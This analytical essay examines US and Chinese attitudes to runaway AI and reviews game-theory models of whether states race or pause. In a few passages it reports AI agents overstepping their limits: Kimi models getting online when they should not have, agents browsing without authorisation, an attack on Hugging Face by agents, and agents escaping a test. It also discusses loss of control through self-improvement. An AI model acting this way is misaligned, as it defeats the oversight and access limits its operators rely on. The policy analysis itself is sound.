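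Trump sounds much less worried, and more afraid of falling behind than of an accident. At the Shenzhen summit he called AI "almost completely good", with "some bad elements" that need watching, and he opposes anything that would "control or stifle" it. Earlier that month he told CBS News that he did not mind guardrails but did not want to put the United States in "a deep second position", as Khaleej Times' *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety* (2026) reports.

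Different groups voice the fear in the two countries. In China, the party's own journal has warned about human survival, while company leaders seem relaxed. In the United States, company leaders issue the warnings and the president plays them down. Outsiders can therefore easily misread either country. Hubinger's estimate is not American policy, and a Chinese diplomat who quoted it to Trump's officials would probably not persuade them. Similarly, Zhipu's enthusiasm does not prove that the party is insincere.

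It is also unclear how much weight to give warnings about AI from people who are still building it. A sceptic in Beijing could dismiss them as advertising, since a company that calls its product dangerous also implies that it is powerful. However, a plea for everyone to slow down would be an odd advertisement, and researchers who resign over the danger no longer have a product to promote.

There is much less evidence about Russia. Cao (2026), a reporter for the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, writes that Maxim Oreshkin, a deputy chief of staff in the Kremlin, told China's foreign minister that Xi's July speech had global significance. Hürriyet Daily News' *China’s Xi says no country should dominate AI* (2026) reports that Russia was also one of the 29 countries that signed the agreement to found Xi's new organisation. Both are better evidence of Russia's relations with Beijing than of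 what the Kremlin fears, because Oreshkin's remark was a guest's compliment reported in the host's newspaper, and a country can join an organisation for AI cooperation without worrying about runaway AI.

### What experts and the public say

Matt Sheehan has twice asked influential members of China's AI policy community to rank a list of AI risks by how much they worried about each over the coming decade. The roughly 12 participants inform government regulation and company policy. They ranked the effect on jobs sixth out of seven in early 2024 and second in early 2026, when it was almost level with misinformation and far ahead of everything else.

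Catastrophic risk was also on the list. Sheehan does not give its rank, but it must have been among the options that ranked far below jobs and misinformation in 2026. That result came before the summer's accidents and might be different now. Sheehan calls the exercises "very unscientific" because the sample was small and selected, and participants may not have said what they really think. He trusts the result on jobs mainly because he saw the same change in policy documents and state media.

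Sheehan attributes the change to a 2024 dispute over driverless taxis that the technology company Baidu was introducing in Wuhan. A local taxi firm complained publicly that technology companies were taking drivers' livelihoods, one of Baidu's cars hit a pedestrian, who was not seriously hurt, and the argument spread across social media. Several policy people told Sheehan independently that this episode made officials take job losses seriously, though he finds the effect out of proportion to the cause. If he is right, a visible accident with a Chinese AI agent could do more to make Chinese leaders fear losing control of AI than any number of reports about OpenAI.

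Expert opinion, including the Tsinghua glossary, is an uncertain guide to policy. Chinese academics debate AI governance intensely, but much of the discussion seems to have limited influence on policymaking, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*.

Surveys of the general public seem to show a large gap between China and the United States. According to an essay in Asterisk, Stanford University's 2026 AI Index reports that more than 85% of Chinese respondents see AI as more beneficial than harmful, compared with less than 45% of Americans. The essay also cites a 2025 report by the University of Queensland and KPMG Australia, in which 73% of Chinese and 52% of American respondents were willing to trust what AI systems produce and share information with them at work. These figures alone don't establish that Americans are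 afraid of AI and Chinese people are not.

The questions do not support that conclusion. Whether AI does more good than harm is a question about net effect. A person who expects great benefits and a 5% chance of disaster can reasonably answer "more good", and so can a person who expects modest benefits and no disaster. The survey counts both in the 85%. Neither question is about superintelligence or a system that escapes control, so a respondent could be very afraid of both and still like using a chatbot at work.

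An essay in Asterisk offers a historical explanation for the rush to adopt AI in China. More than 24 million Chinese workers had lost state-sector jobs by the end of 1999, as the government restructured its enterprises. Others got rich from the same reforms, and many people concluded that the only safe response to a great change was to join it early. The anthropologist Xiang Biao calls this the "last bus" mentality. On this view, someone who rushes to install an AI agent may be acting out of fear of being left behind. The essay reports that 95% of respondents were willing to accept AI and 49% believed it would replace jobs, so at least 44% held both views.

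This is one interpretation, and the essay accepts that much of the enthusiasm is genuine, especially among people who benefited from earlier changes. But even a public afraid of being left behind would not push its government towards restraint. The political pressure on Beijing is more likely to concern jobs, while some American voters and legislators already want a pause.

### Suspicion about motives

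Chinese officials have some grounds to suspect that American talk of AI safety is a way to hold China back. Xi, Chen and Framework 3.0 all object to Washington's technology controls, and a safety rule could easily have the same effect. If the United States proposed that only laboratories with safeguards approved by an American-led body could buy the most powerful chips, an AI safety researcher might see a sensible precaution, but a Chinese official would see another export control. Both could be right, because the rule could reduce the danger from AI and also keep China behind.

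The American suspicion is the opposite, that Chinese safety talk is a way to slow the United States while it leads in AI. Trump argues that deliberately slowing American AI could help China get ahead. But the Chinese texts fit this suspicion poorly, because they rarely contain calls for anyone to slow down. Xi wants AI to run like a fine horse, both fast and steady. Meeting his demands for open-source technology and fewer restrictions would speed China up without necessarily slowing the United States.

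A bid for influence is a more plausible ulterior motive. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, another DigiChina contributor, sees Xi's new organisation as a way to compete with Washington over global rules and draw developing countries towards Chinese technology. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, says Chinese leaders treated the safety of the country's underlying models as a distant concern while those models lagged. As the models approach the frontier, the leaders have more reason to show foreign customers that they take safety worries seriously too. Lu leaves open whether the change is strategic or opportunistic. It could also be sincere, since a government has more reason to fear runaway AI once its own companies might build it.

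Trump also says that "China has no guardrails". This is wrong as a description of Chinese law, which has complex rules on how people may use AI. Some Chinese companies also deliberately limit their models' hacking abilities. But outsiders find it hard to tell how well the safeguards work. Kyle Chan of Brookings told AFP that Chinese laboratories are "scared of revealing things that might hurt their reputation". According to Khaleej Times, American security companies say that Kimi models from the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI found ways to get online when they should not have. In October, a team of investigators reported that a fleet of agents linked to Tencent had sought information from a map app. Tencent admitted some "unintended web-browsing behavior" but said that it had found no deliberate targeting or coordination. Americans who already distrust China will see that answer as a cover-up,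 although American companies have given similar explanations.

One argument for believing the Chinese statements is that the Chinese Communist Party's own interests are at stake. Sheehan and Singer point out that an AI that escapes human control also escapes the party's control. The party does not tolerate independent centres of power, and an AI system that gathered resources and pursued its own goals would be one. On this argument, Chinese leaders would fear uncontrolled AI even if they cared only about staying in power, and American negotiators could rely on that fear without trusting Beijing's good intentions.

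The argument is strongest for AI that the public can use. If it is right, the government would worry about chatbots spreading rumours and about agents on millions of private phones, which is close to what Chen describes. The argument is weaker for AI owned by the army or a trusted laboratory, because the leadership may assume it controls such systems until one acts without orders, such as a drone opening fire. The same concern for survival could also make the party want more powerful AI, to watch its population and to keep up with the United States.

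American negotiators could find out which of these prevails by asking who in the Chinese government must be told if a Chinese laboratory's AI begins to design its own successor, and who can order it to stop. The question has no connection with censorship or chip exports, so an official who has an answer, or is troubled at not having one, probably shares the fear of uncontrolled self-improvement, while one who returns to rumours and export controls probably fears something else.

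## Models of states choosing to race or to pause

A government can sincerely fear runaway AI and still race to build it, because it may fear losing to its rival more. Several researchers have used game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, to work out how much fear would change that decision. Their models are far too simple to predict what Washington or Beijing will do, but they help readers distinguish reasons for restraint that sound alike, and anyone who rejects a result has to say which assumption they dispute.

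### Cutting corners to win

Most later models build on *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team draws a random capability between 0 and a maximum, *µ*, then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works safely, so a team that wins with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster that harms everyone.

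Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team with no enmity does not mind who wins, while a team with *e* = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team could gain by changing only its own choice.

Disaster is more likely when enmity is high and when cutting safety a little speeds up development a lot (low *µ*). Extra competitors usually raise the risk too. More surprisingly, information can also raise the risk. If two bitter enemies (*e* = 1, *µ* = 2) don't know anyone's capability, including their own, both choose full safety and the risk is zero. If each knows only its own capability, the formulas give a 33% chance of disaster. If each also knows the other's, the chance rises to 42%.

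A team that knows only its own capability cuts corners if it is weak, so a reckless team wins only when both are weak. If teams know each other's capability, they cut corners when they are closely matched, which tends to happen more often than both being weak. But openness can lower the risk when the rivals are less hostile. With *e* = 0.5 and *µ* = 1, the risk is 56% when each team knows only its own capability and 42% when both teams know each other's.

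In the older model, the side with the best score always wins, and two hostile governments that showed each other how far their laboratories had got could make the race more dangerous. Taken literally, this would be bad news for confidence-building measures. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) finds that the effect of openness depends on how much luck is involved. It adds a parameter for decisiveness, which determines how surely a small lead in performance brings victory. If decisiveness and enmity are both high, openness is still more dangerous than secrecy. If decisiveness is low enough, cutting corners brings little advantage, and openness becomes safer.

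Emery-Xu and colleagues see the missile race of the late 1950s as a case of harmful secrecy. Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built quickly, and by 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles. It then learned that the Soviet Union had four. Openness also did harm in the space race, where the public launch of Sputnik showed Washington that it was close behind and made it hurry. The paper offers only one example for each combination of secrecy and distance between the rivals, so the examples illustrate the model more than they test it.

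An AI race would probably be highly decisive if it set off an intelligence explosion. Disclosing progress would then be most dangerous when outsiders most wanted it. Publishing a measure such as Anthropic's index of automated research might reassure a rival that is far behind but alarm one that is close.

Being behind can also make a state reckless. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), a draft paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, a trailing state waits if it is weak or only moderately hostile. If it is very hostile and still strong enough to win by taking risks, it cuts corners on safety, and the shared risk falls if it catches up. Stafford and colleagues also find that safer technology can increase the danger, because states may use powerful versions they would otherwise have avoided. Sharing safety techniques with a rival therefore does not necessarily benefit both states.

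### How much fear is enough

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint led by philosophers at KU Leuven in Belgium, ask when a moratorium on superintelligence would serve a state's own interest. Two states each choose to race or to pause, and four quantities decide which choice is better:

- The capability gap is the frontrunner's lead in computing power, research and wealth.
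- The winner's advantage, *W*, runs from 0, where coming second is as good as winning, to 1, where the winner takes everything.
- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, *C*, measures how bad a catastrophe would be. A safe win is worth 1, a safe defeat 1 − *W*, and a catastrophe −*C*.
- Technological uncertainty, *σ*, reflects doubt about whether superintelligence is possible and how surely a lead would bring it.

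A state that races is faster, but if it wins there is a 15% chance that it loses control of what it has built. A state that pauses and still wins does so safely. Roussel and colleagues find four possible situations:

- In harmony, both states fear catastrophe so much that they pause.
- In preemption, both race because each fears the other's victory more than catastrophe. This is likeliest when they are nearly level.
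- In the trust situation, each would pause if it were sure that the other would, but not otherwise.
- In subversion, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races on in the hope of overtaking it.

The following example is a home-made simplification and does not appear in their paper. Two equal states compete for a prize that the winner takes whole (*W* = 1). If both race or both pause, each wins half the time. If only one races, it wins 90% of the time. A winner that raced brings a 15% risk of catastrophe, which costs both states *C*. One state's expected payoffs are then:

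| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **It pauses** | 0.5 | 0.1 − 0.135*C* |
| **It races** | 0.765 − 0.135*C* | 0.425 − 0.15*C* |

A state that races alone, for instance, wins safely with probability 0.9 × 0.85 = 0.765 and causes a catastrophe with probability 0.9 × 0.15 = 0.135.

If the rival pauses, pausing too is better when 0.5 exceeds 0.765 − 0.135*C*, which requires a *C* above about 2. If the rival races, pausing is better only when 0.1 − 0.135*C* exceeds 0.425 − 0.15*C*, which requires a *C* above about 22. The second threshold is much higher because a state that pauses alone gives up most of its chance of victory but lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 15% to 13.5%, since the rival will probably win and its AI is just as dangerous.

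A smaller prize makes restraint easier. With *W* = 0.7, a state that loses safely keeps 0.3, and the two thresholds fall to about 1.1 and 15.

These values of *C* mean little by themselves, but one can restate them as answers to a question for a head of government. Facing certain defeat, how large a risk of catastrophe would you accept for a chance of safe victory? The highest acceptable risk is *W* / (1 + *C*). In the example, a leader whose answer is below about 34% should pause if the rival pauses, but should pause if the rival races only if the answer is below about 4.4%. These thresholds are the same for *W* = 1 and *W* = 0.7.

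When rescaled, *W* / (1 + *C*) also equals what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. So in these models, fearing catastrophe more has the same effect as minding the rival's victory less. Diplomats who cannot increase a rival's fear of AI could instead try to reduce its fear of coming second.

### When the obstacle is trust

Some leaders might plausibly accept a 17% risk of catastrophe to escape defeat, which corresponds to *C* = 5. In the example, their state gets 0.5 if both sides pause, 0.09 if it races alone, −0.325 if both race and −0.575 if it pauses alone. Each state does best by matching what it expects its rival to do, so mutual pausing and mutual racing are both stable, although both states would much prefer mutual pausing.

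People often describe the AI race instead as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would prefer a mutual pause. The example takes this form when *C* is below 2. An agreement would then need penalties, because each side would cheat a partner it knew to be honest. When *C* is between 2 and 22, neither side wants to cheat an honest partner, and reassurance could be enough.

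The more a state fears catastrophe, the less confident it needs to be that its rival will pause. At *C* = 3, it should pause only if it thinks its rival is at least 67% likely to do so. This threshold falls to 38% at *C* = 5 and 14% at *C* = 10. Fear can therefore help an agreement even when it is too weak to make a state pause alone.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the assumptions used to justify racing to superintelligence imply a trust dilemma, not a prisoner's dilemma. If superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and states put survival first, they argue, a race makes great-power war and loss of control over AI more likely, so cooperation is the better choice. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, also reject the prisoner's dilemma as a model of the race. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, roughly means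 AI that can match people at most intellectual work.) They think advocates of racing may overestimate what the winner would gain, and that racing makes the opponent more likely to race. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China with shared risks that build up over time, and finds that these risks could create conditions for cooperation.

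Which description is right depends on how particular governments rank defeat and catastrophe, which theory cannot determine. Asking them does little to reveal it, because in the example a state always gains when its rival pauses, whether it plans to pause too or to race ahead. An honest government and one planning to cheat would therefore both talk about the dangers of AI. This makes it reasonable that American and Chinese officials suspect each other's safety talk, even if both are sincere.

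A clear lead can remove the trust problem. Suppose that *W* = 1, *σ* = 0.1 and the frontrunner would win 88% of the time if both sides behaved alike. By Roussel and colleagues' formulas, the frontrunner should then pause whatever the laggard does once *C* exceeds about 1.4, and the laggard should pause too once *C* exceeds about 3.6. Between these values the result is subversion, in which the laggard races against a frontrunner that has paused. By these figures, a United States confident of a large lead could reasonably pause first. A government unsure of its lead would find this much harder. Roussel and colleagues leave uncertainty about the gap to future work.

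### If only one side is afraid

Roussel and colleagues also give both states the same *C*, although the fears in Washington and Beijing clearly differ. Suppose that in the example one state has *C* = 5 and the other has *C* = 1. The less fearful state races whatever happens, because its *C* is below 2. The more fearful state can predict this and races as well, because its *C* is far below 22, so both behave as they would if neither were afraid.

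If just one state fears the danger, it pauses only when *C* is above 22. Its rival then wins the race nine times out of ten, and the risk of disaster falls by 1.5 percentage points. A frightened government therefore has much more to gain from persuading its rival of the danger than from setting an example by pausing.

The choice also depends on whose AI a government fears. So far, each side has been assumed to consider its own AI as dangerous as the other's. Suppose a government instead puts the risk of catastrophe at 5% if its own laboratories win a race and at 30% if the rival's do. If the rival races, the chance of catastrophe is 27% if the government pauses and 17.5% if it races too. No value of *C* would make this government pause, and greater fear of catastrophe gives it more reason to race.

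The difference in confidence need not be large. If the government puts the risk from the rival's AI at 15% and the risk from its own AI at anything below 12%, fear favours racing. Stafford and colleagues describe a similar motive, in which a state uses a risky technology early partly to stop its rival from cutting corners.

Most governments probably trust their own engineers more than a rival's, so a sincere fear of losing control could easily speed up a race. To prevent this, each side would have to accept that its own AI is about as dangerous as the other's, not just that AI is dangerous. The accidents at American laboratories in 2026 may help a little, because they make it harder for American officials to believe that only China would be careless.

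### Slowing down together

States can watch each other and change speed, which a model with a single choice between racing and pausing leaves out. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can adjust their speed at every moment, from a standstill to full speed. The level of capability that people can handle safely also rises, at a steady fraction *g* of full speed. There is no risk as long as the more advanced firm stays at or below this safety threshold. Above it, a disaster that would end both firms' profits could strike at any time, and tends to become more likely the further the firm goes beyond the threshold. Pacing means that both firms advance exactly as fast as the threshold rises.

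A firm's profit grows at a rate *α* when it develops at full speed and shrinks at a smaller rate *β* when its rival does. If both race, each firm's profit grows at *α* − *β* a year. If both pace, it grows at *g*(*α* − *β*). So racing together earns an extra (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) a year, and the price is the risk of disaster. Fudenberg and Koh convert that changing risk into an "effective hazard", the constant yearly hazard that would make a race from the safety threshold worth the same. Starting from that threshold, joint pacing pays at least as well as joint racing when

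effective hazard ≥ (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*).

If safety advances at half speed (*g* = 0.5) and a race would raise both firms' profits by 10% a year (*α* − *β* = 0.1), pacing requires an effective hazard of at least 5% a year.

A firm whose rival will race regardless cannot slow that rival by slowing itself, so it compares the risk with all the growth it would give up, (1 − *g*)*α*. If *α* is 0.2, this is 10% a year. In this example, then, lasting pacing is impossible when the effective hazard is below 5%, and unconditional racing is no longer an equilibrium when it is above 10%. Between 5% and 10%, both racing and pacing are equilibria, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other. The same trust problem appears in the simpler model, which has quite different mathematics, so it is probably not an artifact of that model.

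The pacing equilibrium would be hard to defend politically in Washington, because the leader has to hold back while the follower continues at full speed until the two are level. Even a willing leader holds back only if capability is not too far ahead of safety. If it is, a pause sacrifices a great deal of growth while existing systems remain dangerous, so the leader prefers to keep racing. A government that delays pacing may therefore no longer want it later. Impatience also favours racing, which is a problem when politicians face an election every few years.

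Hidden capabilities make pacing harder still. AI companies have newer models in their laboratories than the public can see, so Fudenberg and Koh add a lag between developing a capability and revealing it. A side that cheats can race unnoticed during the lag, and by the time its rival responds, it has a lasting lead. With the growth rates above, a constant hazard and future profits discounted at 15% a year, the formula gives a longest tolerable lag of about one year if the hazard is 5.5%, two years if it is 6% and eight years if it is 8%. At 10% or more, pacing can be sustained whatever the lag. Openness therefore matters most when the danger is only just large enough to justify restraint.

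This differs from Armstrong and colleagues' finding that knowing a rival's progress can make things worse, because in their model a team moves only once and can respond to a close rival only by cutting more corners. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can also respond to cheating by racing, and in the middle range this threat deters both from cheating. (Other writers would rely on a threat of sabotage.) Information about progress can therefore support an existing agreement but make an unrestrained race worse. This is an argument for agreeing on restraint before exchanging detailed data on capabilities, or at least at the same time.

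Fudenberg and Koh modeled profit-seeking firms, and suggest only in a footnote that their model might also apply to competition between the United States and China. Two firms can both get richer as AI improves, but military advantage is largely relative. If a rival's progress hurts a state almost as much as its own progress helps, *α* − *β* is close to zero and racing together gains almost nothing. Even a small hazard would then make joint pacing better for both. But the hazard needed to rule out racing depends on *α* alone, so it would not change. Military rivals could therefore have a stronger common interest in pacing than companies do, and still be just as likely to remain stuck in a race.

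### Where the assumptions are weakest

The 15% risk in Roussel and colleagues' model is a judgement based on expert surveys. They cite median forecasts of about 5% for human extinction. In surveys of more than 2,700 researchers, between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome roughly that bad, and an older survey put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 31%. None of these figures measures how much more dangerous a race is than a pause, which is what the model needs. In the example above, the choice of figure makes a great difference:

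| Risk of catastrophe if a racer wins | *C* needed to pause beside a pausing rival | *C* needed to pause beside a racing rival |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | about 8 | about 75 |
| 15% | about 2 | about 22 |
| 30% | about 0.5 | about 8 |

An official who believes in 5% could accept every other part of the argument and still reject a moratorium.

The thresholds also depend on how reliably speed leads to victory. For two equal states with *W* = 1 and *σ* = 0.1, Roussel and colleagues' formulas give a lone racer an 82% chance of winning and put the thresholds at about 1.6 and 8.9. With *σ* = 0.2, the thresholds drop to about 0.8 and 2.2. Doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence therefore favours restraint.

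Evidence of self-improving AI would therefore have two opposite effects. If a laboratory's AI designed most of its own successor, governments would probably become more afraid of losing control, which raises *C*. They would also become more confident that superintelligence is possible and that the first to build it might win outright. Both beliefs raise the amount of fear needed for restraint. The models cannot show which effect would be stronger.

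When both states pause in this model, one of them still wins, but safely. A mutual pause is therefore closer to slow, careful development than to a moratorium under which nobody builds superintelligence. A moratorium would preserve the present balance of power, so its appeal depends on how much a government likes that balance. If a government values the balance at 0.7, on a scale where defeat is 0 and victory is 1, the *C* needed for a mutual pause in the example falls from 2 to about 0.5. If it values the balance at 0.3, the *C* needed rises to about 3.4.

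In all these models, a catastrophe harms both sides. This assumption fits a superintelligence that nobody can bring back under control, but not the accidents of 2026, which harmed particular organisations, or a drone that opens fire in a strait, which harms one side much more than the other. The results therefore concern limits on AI development and have little bearing on human control of force.

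Governments do not know *C*, and can only guess at their rival's. Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived cost is rising, and cite open letters, opinion polls, the Bletchley summit and new AI safety institutes. These show growing concern, but they do not show that any leader considers catastrophe several times worse than defeat. Two of the seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which published a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be safe. Their affiliation is a reason to examine the choice of numbers closely, though anyone can check the algebra.

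Treating each state as a single decision-maker is another large simplification. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that parties competing for office may put short-term gains above the national interest. Companies also have their own incentives. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that when the market is large enough, firms race even though they expect to lose, on average, from reaching AGI. So a government that concluded a pause was in the national interest could still have to impose it on its own companies before it could offer a pause to a rival.

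Finally, people may race for reasons that a payoff table leaves out. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe choices brought faster progress and higher immediate rewards, but built up a risk that could reach 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The researchers concluded that unsafe behaviour could arise from early momentum, the opponent's conduct and fear of falling behind, as well as a taste for risk. The participants were not national leaders, and the risk fell only on the person who took it. But if leaders react similarly, a convincing sign that their rival had slowed down might change their behaviour more than better estimates of the danger.

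## Arguments over whether military competition raises or lowers the risk

Formal models of an AI race assume that racing makes AI more dangerous, and predict how states would respond. Government advisers disagree about whether that assumption is true. Some think rivalry between armed states makes uncontrollable AI more likely. Others worry more that a careful country will fall behind a careless one.

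In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define a state as racing if it makes its decisions about frontier AI mainly to reach AGI before its competitors. Such a state will avoid rules that slow its own developers and try to slow other states' developers. By this definition, a country can buy thousands of armed drones without racing.

The same two philosophers later extended the argument to international relations with Matthew Rendall in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026). They warn that a country that races could lose the race, start a war, or lose control of AI altogether. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026), Dodge and Hochberg argue that the United States should develop AI as fast as it can and keep the technology from China. Dodge works at the National Institute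 for Public Policy, an American think tank, and Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies. Both papers rely heavily on inference because nobody has yet built a superintelligence.

### Haste, and what a lead would buy

Developers can build powerful AI faster if they ignore safety, so a government in a hurry may be tempted to neglect it. Rendall and colleagues expect a race to leave less time, less money and fewer people for alignment research, which tries to make AI pursue the goals its makers intend.

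There is good evidence that people use the race as an argument against rules. OpenAI has argued that restrictions on using copyrighted material would damage America's chances against China, and the US government's 2025 AI plan has "Winning the Race" in its title. There is less evidence that military rivalry has caused anyone to cut safety work. *Against racing to AGI* notes that in 2024 OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI smarter than people, and had reportedly broken a promise to give this work 20% of its computing power. But commercial competition alone could explain the decision to disband the team.

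Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whose 2024 essays reportedly influenced policymakers in Washington, argued instead that the United States should race to secure a "healthy lead". It could use part of that lead to work on alignment if an intelligence explosion began, and it could negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength.

The imaginary laboratory, whose AI designs a successor in a week but whose engineers need four weeks to check it, gives a rough estimate of how much checking such a lead would allow. Suppose the laboratory is 26 weeks ahead of a rival that works at the same speed and checks nothing. If the leader starts to check every design, it produces one generation every four weeks while the rival produces four. The rival catches up after about 35 weeks, by which time the leader has checked eight successors. Aschenbrenner's plan works if eight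 are enough, for instance because checked systems can help to check the next ones. If they are not, the leader faces its original choice again, now without a lead.

The leader would also have to want to use its lead this way, and Rendall and colleagues doubt that the current American government does. They write that it seeks "global AI dominance" and has shown little concern for alignment. They also say that in early 2025 its cost-cutters set out to dismiss all federal employees still on probation, a group that included most of the government's AI staff.

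Dodge and Hochberg give a counterexample. In June 2026, a letter from the Commerce Department led Anthropic to withdraw its Mythos and Fable models from public release, supposedly because Amazon researchers had found ways around the safeguards. The US government was therefore willing to hold back a leading American product over a security concern. But the concern was misuse, and withdrawing a model does not give engineers more time to check its successor.

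The usual reasons for racing also discourage the leading country from giving up any of its lead. On 8 September 2026 Bessent said there would be "no day after tomorrow" if China won the AI race, according to The Straits Times' *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*. An official who believes this will rarely think a lead is large enough to give any of it up, particularly if he is unsure of its size.

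Advocates of speed also argue that safety research may depend on capable AI, because researchers learn more from systems that resemble the dangerous ones, and because capable systems may do some of the research themselves. Slowing AI down would then slow the safety work too. *Against racing to AGI* presents this argument fairly but rejects their conclusion. The argument is a good reason to build capable systems at some point, but a weaker reason to build them before anyone else, because engineers who have a year to study a new model will learn more about it than engineers who have a month.

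### Secrecy

A government that treats AI as a weapon will probably keep AI failures secret. Rendall and colleagues expect a race to make developers more secretive, hampering public debate, and to make joint US-China safety research much harder. This is an inference, but the accidents of 2026 give it some support. METR and Redwood could explain the attack on Hugging Face only because OpenAI let outsiders read its agents' reasoning. An air force whose agents had broken into a foreign company would be much less likely to allow outsiders that access.

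The argument for secrecy is that openness makes theft easier. In September, three American agencies, including the FBI, accused Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and other Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens, the units of data that models process, from American models. The Straits Times reports that the agencies thought the Chinese government might have known. The technique, called distillation, involves training one model on another's answers. Bessent told a House committee that the term was "a polite scientific word for steal", according to Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*.

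As evidence of misuse, Dodge and Hochberg cite Anthropic's November 2025 disclosure that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code, the company's coding tool, to carry out 80 to 90% of an espionage campaign. The group attacked about 30 organisations and got into roughly four.

The evidence of theft and misuse is therefore more concrete than the evidence that secrecy has hidden a dangerous failure, although the accusers are parties to the rivalry. But evidence of theft and misuse does not justify hiding failures. Distillation requires only access to a model's answers, and the spies used a commercial product, so keeping accident reports secret would not have stopped either. Tighter control over who may use a model might have stopped them, and better protection of a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, would help prevent theft of the model itself.

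A state could guard its models and still publish its safety methods and reports of its accidents. Rendall and colleagues recommend sharing solutions to alignment because no state gains when a rival loses control of a superintelligence. They point out that the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, which hinder unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon.

AI safety methods are harder to share safely than warhead locks, which do not make a warhead more destructive. A full account of how agents escaped from a test also teaches readers how to escape from one, and a method that makes an agent follow orders more reliably also makes it a better weapon. Stafford and colleagues' finding that safer technology can tempt states to use more powerful versions is another reason for caution.

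Theft also matters to the argument about haste, because a front-runner whose models are stolen has no lead left to use for safety work. Some analysts whom Rendall and colleagues cite think espionage could make any advantage short-lived. Critics of racing can reasonably conclude from this that a lead is less valuable than it looks. Advocates can also reasonably conclude that laboratories need better security, which would make a lead more valuable again.

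### Leaving decisions to machines

Speed can push people out of military decisions even if nobody wants an autonomous weapon. Suppose a warship detects an incoming missile 60 seconds before impact, and its officer needs 20 seconds to decide whether the threat is real. If the enemy then builds a missile that arrives within 15 seconds of detection, the navy must either let software fire or risk losing the ship. Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to accelerate this trend and leave less time to decide in a crisis.

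Rendall and colleagues worry most about nuclear weapons. They doubt that every nuclear power would leave the decision to launch to people, even though several governments have given assurances that they will. They treat the Soviet Union's "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating a launch, and think automation might appeal to a weaker state that is losing ground. If so, a country that pulls far ahead in military AI could make its rival's nuclear arsenal more dangerous.

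Commanders also have good reasons to demand reliable systems, because a weapon that might fire on friendly ships or start a war by mistake is useless to them and they would have to answer for the result. Armed forces could therefore be stricter customers than the public, and could fund research into dependable AI. This argument too is inferred from what commanders ought to want.

But commanders also want to survive, and war changes which risks they will accept. In peacetime, a navy might reject software that fires wrongly once in a hundred engagements. In a war where waiting for an officer to decide means losing one ship in ten, the same software looks worth the risk. Liao's prediction that commanders under pressure will come to rely on AI recommendations fits this reasoning.

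Reliability is also different from control. If software picks the right target 999 times in 1,000 but acts too fast for anyone to intervene, the one mistake can't be stopped, and a run of successes makes an officer less likely to look for it. Tests are a poor guide to how a system will behave when an enemy is trying to fool it. Rendall and colleagues cite extensive evidence that clever adversaries can manipulate frontier models. They add that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already broken into its systems, so both sides would expect to win.

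AI might still make better decisions than tired and frightened people. Rendall and colleagues accept that it could reduce misperception and help monitor arms agreements. But they also cite Kenneth Payne, a writer on AI and strategy, who argues that a machine built to assume rational opponents might have made mistakes in the Cuban missile crisis that American and Soviet officials avoided. Wargames are the nearest available test of that argument.

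### Pausing alone

"We can't pause on AI. China won't pause," Bessent said, according to NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'*. His warnings in September seemed to be aimed at Americans who object to large data centres near their homes, according to a Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times, so they are weak evidence of how he would respond to a proposed treaty.

Bessent assumes that China would carry on if the United States stopped, and that a Chinese lead would be much worse than an American one. He told the House committee that it matters "whether the good guys or the bad guys have this". That claim is about what the winner would do with AI, and is no reason to think that China is more likely than the United States to lose control of it.

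Dodge and Hochberg argue that American courts and agencies would enforce a treaty against American companies, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that nobody in China obeyed it. Because China is behind in advanced models and chips, they say, it would gain from a treaty that slowed others while it secretly sped up. They cite China's record under trade agreements and several older failures of arms control. This evidence supports distrust of an agreement that nobody can check, but it does not show what China would do about a danger to itself. Chinese officials also rarely ask anyone to slow down.

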